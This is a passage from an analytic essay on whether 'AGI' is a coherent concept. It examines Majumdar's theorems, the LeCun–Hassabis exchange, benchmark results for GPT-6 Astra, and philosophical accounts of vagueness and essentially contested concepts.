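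A related theorem on robustness contains a mistake. Majumdar's axiom allows a small change to a task to harm the agent's performance in up to a fraction δ of cases. He claims that the axiom fails if performance suffers in any fraction of cases above zero. The proof relies on 1 being no greater than 1 − δ, which is true only if δ is zero. If δ is 5 per cent and a change harms performance in 1 per cent of cases, the agent still satisfies the axiom.

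One of the remaining results supports almost the opposite of the conclusion Majumdar draws from it. It limits the expected gap between an agent's average score on *n* practice tasks and its average on fresh ones to √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* measures how much information about the practice tasks the agent has absorbed. If *I* is 2, the gap is at most 0.2 after a hundred tasks and 0.02 after ten thousand. A smaller *I* lowers this limit, which makes practice scores a better guide to scores on fresh tasks. Majumdar instead infers that when *I* is small, success in practice can't reliably show that ability will carry over to fresh tasks.

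Majumdar's last argument uses Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Being an AGI is a property of behaviour, so Majumdar concludes that no procedure can certify that a program is an AGI, and that no AI can certify this of itself or its successors.

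The same limit applies to whether a program ever prints the number 7 or always adds correctly, yet "adds correctly" still has a meaning. Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and programmers do prove that particular sorting routines sort correctly. Majumdar's budget weakens the argument further because it limits the agent's running time. With a finite list of tasks and a fixed time limit, an examiner could in principle determine whether an agent meets the definition by running it on every task.

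Anyone who can draw tasks at random from the stated distribution can test an agent on a sample of them, which is much easier than certifying its generality. An agent that fails more than 1 per cent of the tasks has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing three hundred in a row. Passing all three hundred is therefore good evidence of breadth, though not proof. Majumdar says that plans for AI to improve itself repeatedly are ill-posed if they rely on the AI certifying its own generality. This objection applies only to plans that demand certainty, and engineers who improve a system usually settle for tests.

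The theorems add less than the notation. Majumdar calls it a category error to predict when AGI will arrive without naming a distribution of tasks. He has a point about predictions that leave the tasks open, since two people could watch the same machine at work and never agree on whether such a prediction had come true. His objection doesn't apply to a forecast that lists the tasks, the standard and the permitted cost.

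### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, quarrelled publicly over the same question. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. He thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because we can't remember enough possible continuations. He had made the same point in an earlier lecture, reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, where he called humans "highly specialized" and said we can only consider problems we are able to imagine.

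Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he said that brains are extremely general in the sense that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is general. A Turing machine can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and Hassabis regards both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

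Goldfeder and his co-authors, including LeCun, replied a few months later, denying that they had confused anything. In their view, humans are neither universal, meaning able to act intelligently in every computable environment, nor general in Hassabis's sense. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, it has limited memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

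They are right about the fraction, but the same argument would make every brain and computer count as specialised. Twenty switches have about a million possible settings, and the number of functions that assign 0 or 1 to each setting has more than 300,000 digits. No brain or computer could represent more than a tiny fraction of those functions. Almost all of them are patternless lists of a million entries, which can be learned only by heart and which nobody has any reason to learn. If we measure generality by counting functions this way, Kasparov and Deep Blue are both extremely specialised, and we lose the difference between them that made people want the word "general".

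Hassabis's sense of the word has the opposite problem, because too many things satisfy it. A simple program could try every possible program, shortest first, until it found one that fitted its data. With enough time and memory, it would learn anything computable. But there are more possible 300-bit programs than atoms in the observable universe, so in practice it would learn almost nothing. Majumdar's definition sets a budget where Hassabis's requires only "enough" time and memory. A learner with a limited budget has to favour some problems over others, and Hassabis had already conceded that finite systems do.

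His examples of human achievement raise a further difficulty, because no single person invented science or could build a 747. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish the range of one educated adult from that of humanity as a whole, in which some people become doctors and others plumbers. A machine could match the first and still fall far short of the second. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that people who have computers and belong to organisations come closer to general intelligence than people on their own, though institutions have blind spots too.

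The two men hardly disagree about chess. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player in history, isn't objectively good at the game, because it isn't difficult to write a program that beats him. He is good compared with people but bad compared with programs. Someone who calls him good at chess normally leaves the comparison unstated because everyone knows what it is.

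Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "AGI". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, another forum post, points out that LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which most people who talk about AGI would call AGI. But his side also has a practical proposal. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), meaning intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans have no ability. They want researchers to aim at fast learning and to stop treating human abilities as the limit.

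Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a goal should be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that existing definitions of AGI fail at least one of these requirements. They call definitions based on human abilities or paid work inconsistent, because such definitions cover only some tasks and so aren't really general. But covering only some tasks contradicts "general" only if the word means "without any restriction". A general store, for example, doesn't sell everything. If OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean a machine that does most valuable work, the name may be badly chosen, but the definition is not contradictory.

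SAI also leaves a choice open, because somebody has to decide which tasks are "important", just as somebody has to decide which work is economically valuable. Goldfeder and colleagues regard the speed of adaptation to new tasks as a clear measure of progress, but a machine may learn languages quickly and carpentry slowly, and its overall speed depends on how much weight each is given. SAI may be a better goal for research, but its definition depends on a choice of tasks as much as AGI's does.

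### Relative and incoherent

Physicists had a similar experience with the word "simultaneous". Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a moving train. Someone standing on the embankment, halfway between the two strikes, finds that they happened at the same moment. A passenger in the middle of the train finds that the one at the front happened first. Einstein concluded in 1905 that two such observers can both be right, because events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference (roughly, the observer's state of motion). Nobody had noticed the missing parameter because it makes no detectable difference at ordinary speeds.

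Physicists still call events simultaneous, but they specify a frame of reference. Some judgements about timing don't depend on the frame. If a light signal could travel from one event to another, all observers agree about which came first, however they are moving. Similarly, some comparisons of generality don't depend on how tasks are weighted. A machine that beats another at every task in a family scores higher overall whatever the weights.

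The comparison is limited because physicists have exact formulas for converting measurements from one frame to another, whereas we can't calculate a machine's score on one set of tasks from its score on a different set. Generality is more like biological fitness in this way. Thick fur helps an animal in the Arctic and harms it in the Sahara, so fitness depends on the environment, but biologists still consider it a meaningful concept. They also call some species generalists. Rats are generalists because they live in sewers, barns and forests and eat almost anything, even though they would die on the sea floor. Koalas are not, because they eat little except eucalyptus. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves cite ecologists to show that generalist organisms are rarely the best in any one place, and they don't call the term inconsistent.

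An animal's environment exists whether or not anyone studies it, but people have to choose the tasks that define AGI, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that this choice involves values. That makes agreement harder to reach, but it doesn't make claims about AGI meaningless. A decathlon result still means something even though a committee drew up the points table. "This machine is an AGI" is incomplete until the speaker or the context indicates which tasks matter, and then it is true or false, except in some borderline cases. People can even leave the tasks unstated as long as the answer is the same for every list that anyone seriously proposes.

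## Do the definitions of AGI agree about today's systems?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia made the chips used to train Astra and, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February.

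Neither man named a test that Astra had passed. Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that most people would say AGI had arrived with either the previous model, Astra, or the next model.

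Two Australian researchers rejected the claim in interviews with Information Age, but for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. His objection works only if "AGI" has a definite enough meaning for Astra to fall short of it. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said there was no stable definition to judge Astra by. OpenAI has sometimes described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools and memory.

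A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. They included Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to produce something its designers can't explain. The comparison also covered Nilsson's employment test, Wozniak's coffee test and Google DeepMind's levels. The society found no generally accepted test for AGI, and nobody had yet tried Astra on some of the proposed tests. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

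The society also included ten tasks chosen by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who regard success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Marcus credits Astra with one or two of the ten, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026). Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks seem more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

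### Two scores for one model

The most striking direct result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed to finish each level. A model's score compares the number of actions it takes with the number people needed. In an earlier round, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 0.5% for both models.

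ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The two tests used different harnesses, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back.

Astra reasons privately before it acts. The standard harness discards that reasoning before the next request, leaving the model only the notes it wrote for itself. A person playing under these conditions would lose their train of thought after every move and have to continue the game from their notes. The other harness, called the provider adapter, keeps the reasoning from one request to the next. When the record grows too long, the adapter shortens it with a feature called compaction.

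OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model that summer. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent once it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. Without those settings, it had to work out each game afresh before every action. The official harness also discarded the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

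Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. They range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, but stay between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, even with extra reasoning switched off. If Astra had been unable to understand the games, better memory should not have helped so much.

So "Astra" could refer either to the trained model with the thinnest possible interface or to the model together with the memory that OpenAI's customers get. ARC Prize reports both scores and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. This strictness is reasonable because a harness can contain its makers' solutions. The Decoder describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-built harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness was designed for and zero on an unfamiliar one.

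But the adapter supplies memory, not strategies for particular games, and the human players kept their memories too. The score of 99.9 per cent is therefore the fairer comparison with people, while 62.7 per cent is better for comparing models from different companies. The comparison with people is less clearly fair when a harness adds tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30 per cent without the company's software. Opus 5 could write and run its own programs as it played, which the human testers could not. The run also covered 25 games, apparently the public ones, so its score isn't directly comparable with Astra's.

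With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize still wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do, but the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people learn to do.

### Puzzles and paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so results on puzzle games are weak evidence for or against a system meeting that definition. TechRepublic noted that the launch materials for Astra left out GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable work.

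The Remote Labor Index fills part of the gap by testing AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for Astra. Astra had finished puzzle levels in about half as many actions as a typical player, but it fell short of professionals on roughly four projects in five.

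Freelance projects are a small and unusual part of the economy, so the index can't settle whether a machine meets OpenAI's definition. But it's hard to argue that Astra does, because a system that outperforms people at *most* valuable work should be able to complete more than a fifth of the projects that need only a computer. That may change soon, since the best agent completed 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025.

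### The argument that general intelligence is already here

Seven months before Astra's release, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argued in *Nature* that machines already had general intelligence. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, uses a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say we can still recognise clear cases, since people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. They set aside the view that nobody has general intelligence, which they consider coherent but remote from most discussion of AI.

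Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines as we judge people, by their conversation, behaviour and problem-solving. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their point that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. Their evidence, in an extract on the website Briefly, includes a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. They think we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker grounds.

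They then argue against adding further conditions. A machine need not set its own goals, because an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still count as intelligent. It need not have a body, because we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. It also does not matter that language models need far more examples than children do, because someone who takes ten years to master chess is as good a player as someone who reaches the same level in one.

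The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objected to the definition itself. He argued that a machine could pass any typed test by looking up its replies in an enormous table that covered every possible typed conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concluded that intelligence is not just a matter of behaviour, and that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence.

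This argument works against a definition based on behaviour alone. It is weaker against the claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, because the table would be too large to fit in the universe, so a real machine that converses well must work some other way. Maudlin adds that language models show how a much smaller unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

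Another commenter, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet they say that critics who insist on tasks that need a body are showing a bias towards humans. They could restore consistency by answering that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but they would then be choosing which tasks count.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI as success on benchmarks. They argue that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that later authors weakened it, some by turning it into an economic idea. But Gubrud, who used the term first, was already describing machines that could replace people in industrial and military work.

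Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, the models were confident and people held back. They take this to show that similar behaviour can come from different processes. But misplaced confidence is also behaviour, and a more thorough test would detect it, so the study is a better argument against narrow tests than against judging machines by what they do.

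Their strongest evidence was that models of the time handled novelty poorly. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened that objection, at least for small worlds with fixed rules. Results from freelance work suggest it still partly holds elsewhere.

*Turing cycles* (2026) makes the simpler complaint that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same. The difference matters because a machine can be general without being especially good at anything. In Musser's report, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of performance, as DeepMind's scheme does. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which could barely string sentences together but would attempt almost anything. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean a machine that can replace most office workers can agree with him about what those models could do and still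 deny that they were AGI.

Whether the two chess players are equally intelligent also depends on the definition. They have equal skill, but if intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill, as Chollet proposes, the one who needed ten years showed less of it, other things being equal. The AI researcher Joscha Bach has a similar objection to current systems. He told Musser that a truly intelligent machine would not need to consume the whole internet. Astra used few actions, but that doesn't answer Bach's objection, because ARC Prize counts what the model does inside a game and not the vast amount of text it learned from beforehand.

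### A score out of a hundred

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid arguing about clear cases by giving each system a percentage. They weight ten abilities equally: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. When they published the scheme in October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, the highest of the systems they tested (Fortune, 2026), so neither was AGI by their definition.

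The total score hides large differences between abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes today's systems as strong on tasks that draw on dense knowledge and severely deficient in storing long-term memories. A machine that was perfect at everything else but could never retain anything new would score 90 per cent, yet an employer might find it useless for any job that involves getting to know clients. If the score gave more weight to memory, the same machine could be much further from AGI.

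As with ARC-AGI-3, the result also depends on what counts as the machine's own memory. Hendrycks and colleagues think a very long working record masks the gap in storage. Brockman disagrees in the Stratechery interview. He treats the choice between memory inside the model and notes on a scratchpad as a technical detail, and cares about whether the whole system can learn and adapt. We can't assume that GPT-5's score applies to Astra, which is a year newer, and part of any new score would depend on which view is right.

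### One system, several verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies five families of definition to one claim, that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the battery of ten abilities and Chollet's approach did not, and the economic definition gave no answer without evidence that the systems could replace workers. The verdicts on Astra are similarly divided:

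| Definition or test | Evidence about Astra | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Wide range of tasks, at any level (Agüera y Arcas) | Models already had this before Astra | Yes |
| Almost all human cognitive tasks, judged as we judge people (Chen and colleagues) | The authors accepted weaker models | Yes, by their reasoning |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | About 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index | Probably not |
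| Any skill a human can learn, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 | Not shown |
| Full marks on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 scored 57 per cent in 2025 | Unsettled |
| At least eight of ten chosen tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | One or two, by Marcus's count | No |

These definitions disagree because Astra's abilities are uneven, or "jagged" as AI researchers say. Suppose we score two imaginary machines on mathematics, puzzles, design work and household chores, where 100 means as good as a skilled person. The first scores 60 on everything. The second scores 100 on mathematics, 100 on puzzles, 30 on design and 10 on chores, so its average is also 60. If the pass mark is 80, the first machine fails however we weight the tasks. The second passes with 100 if we count only mathematics and puzzles, but fails with 20 if we count only design and chores.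 If a definition requires competence at *every* task, the second machine fails because it scores only 10 on chores.

People's abilities are uneven too, but much less so in the areas our tests were made to measure. Someone who can solve research problems in mathematics can nearly always follow a client's instructions, so examiners can test a few abilities and assume the rest. That assumption fails for machines, so definitions that would give the same answer for almost any person give different answers for them.

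Raw benchmark scores are a poor guide to this unevenness. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also lists 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. Almost everyone would do badly on that exam, so 57 per cent doesn't indicate a weakness relative to people. ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index are more informative because both compare the machine with humans, and there the contrast is stark. The ranking of models also changes from test to test. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores were the best on record, but TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* reports that several Claude models beat it on Humanity's Last Exam.

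Jaggedness also makes it easy to overstate what one system can do by combining its best results with those of others. A company can have one machine that excels at mathematics and another that excels at office work without having a single machine that does both. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As the AGI Society points out, the proposed proof came from a more capable internal model, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check it.

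### 2047 or 2116

Experts can also give very different answers to nearly the same question. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites, was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. Others were asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast was an even chance by 2116.

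An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job at about the same time. Slow adoption can't explain the 69 years between the dates, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would choose to do. Grace and colleagues suspected that the wording had affected the answers.

Some differences between the questions make that plausible. "Task" suggests something short and well defined, like an item on a benchmark, whereas "occupation" suggests something like a surgeon's whole working life. The people who forecast when occupations would be automated had also just considered several particular jobs and named one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest case could easily make a forecast decades later. The survey doesn't show how much each of these differences mattered.

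The dates are now mainly of historical interest, because respondents gave them almost three years before Astra and the forecasts were already moving quickly. A similar survey in 2022 had produced 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the forecasts moved forward by 13 and 48 years in a single year. But the gap between the two forecasts still shows how headlines can mislead. A journalist writing in 2023 could have truthfully reported that experts expected machines to be able to do all human work in 24 years or in 93, depending on which question the journalist cited.

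## Does vagueness make AGI a bad concept?

Toner writes that one person may use "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 with some tools attached, another may mean an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third may mean a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. She calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud" because it covers many related ideas instead of one.

The differences between definitions of AGI did little harm while every real system was far from meeting any of them. Toner thinks today's best systems satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so listeners now take the word to mean different things. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student and then a PhD graduate, a machine might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Progress was uneven, so the differences matter. Toner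 dates the problem to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way that earlier systems were not.

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offered a more forgiving comparison, likening progress toward AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. Disputes about whether the car has arrived grow as it gets close, but they don't show that the destination doesn't exist. A driver leaving Los Angeles doesn't need a definition of the Bay Area. In Santa Cruz, the passengers may start to argue, because some people count the town as part of the region and others don't. In the middle of San Francisco, they would all agree that they have arrived.

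Toner could accept all of this, because her complaint is about giving directions. If one passenger wants to go to San Francisco, another to San Jose and a third to Napa, "head for the Bay Area" is good advice while they are in Los Angeles but useless once they reach Oakland. But Irving's comparison also raises the question of whether any machine would satisfy all the definitions of AGI.

### Heaps, calculators and Astra

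Philosophers usually credit Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC, with the paradox of the heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap. If one grain is not a heap, then two grains are not, and if two are not, then three are not. After 999,999 such steps, we conclude that a million grains are not a heap. A similar argument applies to AGI. A machine that can do 1 per cent of human jobs is not an AGI, and being able to do one more per cent never seems to turn a machine into one, so a machine that can do every job is not an AGI either.

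The most drastic response, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), is to accept the argument and conclude that vague terms are incoherent or apply to nothing. That conclusion would cover "AGI", but also "bald", "old" and "blue". Most philosophers who study vagueness look for a mistake in the argument instead. The encyclopedia's *Vagueness* describes another difficulty for the drastic response, which is that the word "vague" seems to have borderline cases too. Anyone who calls vague terms incoherent may therefore be using an incoherent term.

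According to supervaluationism, one popular account of vagueness, a vague word can be made exact in various admissible ways, called precisifications. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose, for simplicity, that "heap" has only three precisifications, which require at least 50, 100 and 200 grains. Then a thousand grains are a heap, and three grains are not. "A hundred and twenty grains are a heap" is true on the first two precisifications and false on the last, so it is neither true nor false.

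This also explains what is wrong with the paradox. The argument assumes that adding one grain never turns something into a heap. If a heap needs 50 grains, that assumption fails at the fiftieth grain, and if it needs 100, it fails at the hundredth. The assumption is false on every way of making "heap" precise, and therefore false, even though no single grain makes the difference on all of them.

We can treat the definitions of AGI in the same way. "A pocket calculator is an AGI" is false on all of them, because a calculator can't do anyone's job, learns nothing and is good only at arithmetic. "GPT-6 Astra is an AGI" is true on some definitions and false on others. On this account, then, Brockman's opinion that "we're there" was neither true nor false, and neither are flat denials. "Astra either is an AGI or isn't" is still true, because it holds on every definition.

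Some of the uncertainty about Astra comes from missing information rather than vagueness. The entry on vagueness gives the example of a mother who can't tell by looking at her son whether he is obese, so she calculates his body mass index. He is a borderline case in the strict sense only if no possible inquiry could settle the question. Tests could likewise show how well Astra does on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues chose, but not whether those abilities are what "AGI" means.

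A machine that outdoes every human at everything would be an AGI on nearly every definition. "Everything" has to include learning new skills from little experience, or the machine might fail Chollet's definition. But the program Pennachin and Goertzel describe also has worries and feelings, and one of Toner's three speakers wanted a machine that works like a brain. A machine could outdo everyone without having feelings or working like a brain. We therefore have to either add these features to the imagined machine or treat such definitions as giving "AGI" a different sense.

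There is a good reason to treat them as a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended. Someone who says "child" can explain that they meant a son or daughter of any age. They can't make "child" literally mean a person under eighteen just by intending it, because the ordinary word has no such exact boundary. By this test, "AGI" is both ambiguous and vague. A speaker can explain that they meant a conscious machine, or one that replaces workers, and both are familiar uses. But they can't make "most economically valuable work" mean exactly 73 per cent of it just by intending it. Toner's three speakers disagree mainly because of ambiguity, which they could resolve by asking one another what they mean. Once they have chosen a sense, its vagueness still leaves them with clear cases and disputed ones,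 much as Irving's comparison suggests.

A rival view holds that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. Astra would then either be an AGI or not, but nobody could ever find out which. This preserves ordinary logic, but it wouldn't help people who have to decide whether AGI has arrived.

### Could the dispute ever end?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". He meant that competent people will keep disagreeing about how to apply them, with respectable arguments on every side, and that no evidence will settle the disagreement.

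*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that intelligence, and with it general intelligence, has several of the features Gallie described. The term is appraisive, in that calling something intelligent credits it with an achievement. The achievement is complex, so people can disagree about which parts matter most. New cases can change the standard. Rival parties also know that others use the term differently, and they use this to their advantage. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets another of Gallie's conditions, that all parties accept the authority of a common exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate, because all the definitions the paper scores compare machines with people. But some use what a worker produces as the standard and others use how efficiently an ordinary person learns, so it is doubtful that they share an exemplar.

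Even if AGI met all of Gallie's conditions, it would not be incoherent. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* cites scholars who regard privacy as essentially contested and welcome the disagreement because it lets the concept adapt to new technology and social settings. Courts still enforce privacy laws despite this disagreement.

The charge is also less convincing because AGI differs from Gallie's examples. Two people who disagree about democracy may want conflicting things, such as more power for majorities and more protection for minorities, and no change in a country's government could satisfy them both. But a machine can improve at everything at once. If one eventually outdid every human at everything, people who had disagreed about Astra would have little left to argue about except the machine's inner life. *Definitional alignment* predicts only that evidence about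 capabilities will not end the dispute by itself, which is plausible while machines have uneven abilities but less so if their weaknesses disappear.

In the meantime, the paper proposes a procedure for comparing definitions. It is meant for governments and others who have to live with definitions that somebody else wrote. An assessor grades each definition on whether independent judges could agree that a system had passed, and on whether the definition requires breadth or lets a claimant choose favourable tasks afterwards. The other grades are for saying whether the system must set its own goals, for naming a standard of comparison, and for keeping the same meaning over time. The paper's own grades are as follows:

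| What the definition measures | Clear test | Breadth | Position on autonomy | Standard of comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating humans at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing workers (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of performance and breadth (DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
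| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The assessor doesn't add up the grades. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, which outsiders can check the decision, and who may change the rule. A company that profits from announcing AGI may still have written a good definition, but a government would want to know about that conflict of interest before adopting it.

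The grades measure how well each definition would settle public claims that AGI has arrived, and the paper accepts that other purposes need other strengths. For example, someone who wants a warning early enough to take precautions should tolerate false alarms. The paper's only author also chose the definitions and did all the grading, so we don't yet know whether other assessors would agree. A government can use the procedure to see what it would be accepting with each definition, and from whom, but it would still have to choose one itself.

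### Who gains from an unclear word?

Other critics worry more about the harm the word does in the meantime. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al.) argues that talk of AGI worsens six traps. A shared word gives researchers an *illusion of consensus* about their goals. It also encourages *bad science*, since no experiment can refute a claim about something undefined. Researchers *presume value-neutrality* when they treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one. In a *goal lottery*, researchers adopt a goal because of incentives or luck, though it has too little merit of its own. *Generality debt* builds up when people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. *Normalized exclusion* keeps affected communities and experts from other fields out of decisions about the goals of AI research.

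Of the traps, vagueness contributes most to the illusion of consensus, bad science and generality debt. The paper lists eight different things that "generality" can mean in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people. A perfect definition would not remove the other traps. A company could define AGI exactly and still choose it as a goal because it looked profitable, without consulting anyone whose job was at stake.

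In response to the objection that AGI only needs a better definition, the co-authors concede that proposals such as DeepMind's levels may avoid some of the traps. They still want researchers to give up AGI as the field's guiding goal, partly because they prefer many specific goals to one. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" suggest so much that people will project hopes and fears onto them, however carefully researchers define them. The history of the term "artificial intelligence", which has attracted inflated hopes since the 1950s, gives this prediction some support.

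In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) make a more political complaint. They call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and they say its definitions mainly suit the economic interests of the people trying to build it. For example, they cite former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's suggestion that we needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender advise readers to ask which social or political problems someone who talks about AGI wants to paper over.

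The question is sensible to ask about any large promise, because a speaker's stake in a claim is a reason to check it. But that stake doesn't make the claim meaningless. Hanna and Bender plainly think Schmidt's promise is a bad reason to ignore emissions, and they couldn't judge it if they had no idea what he was promising.

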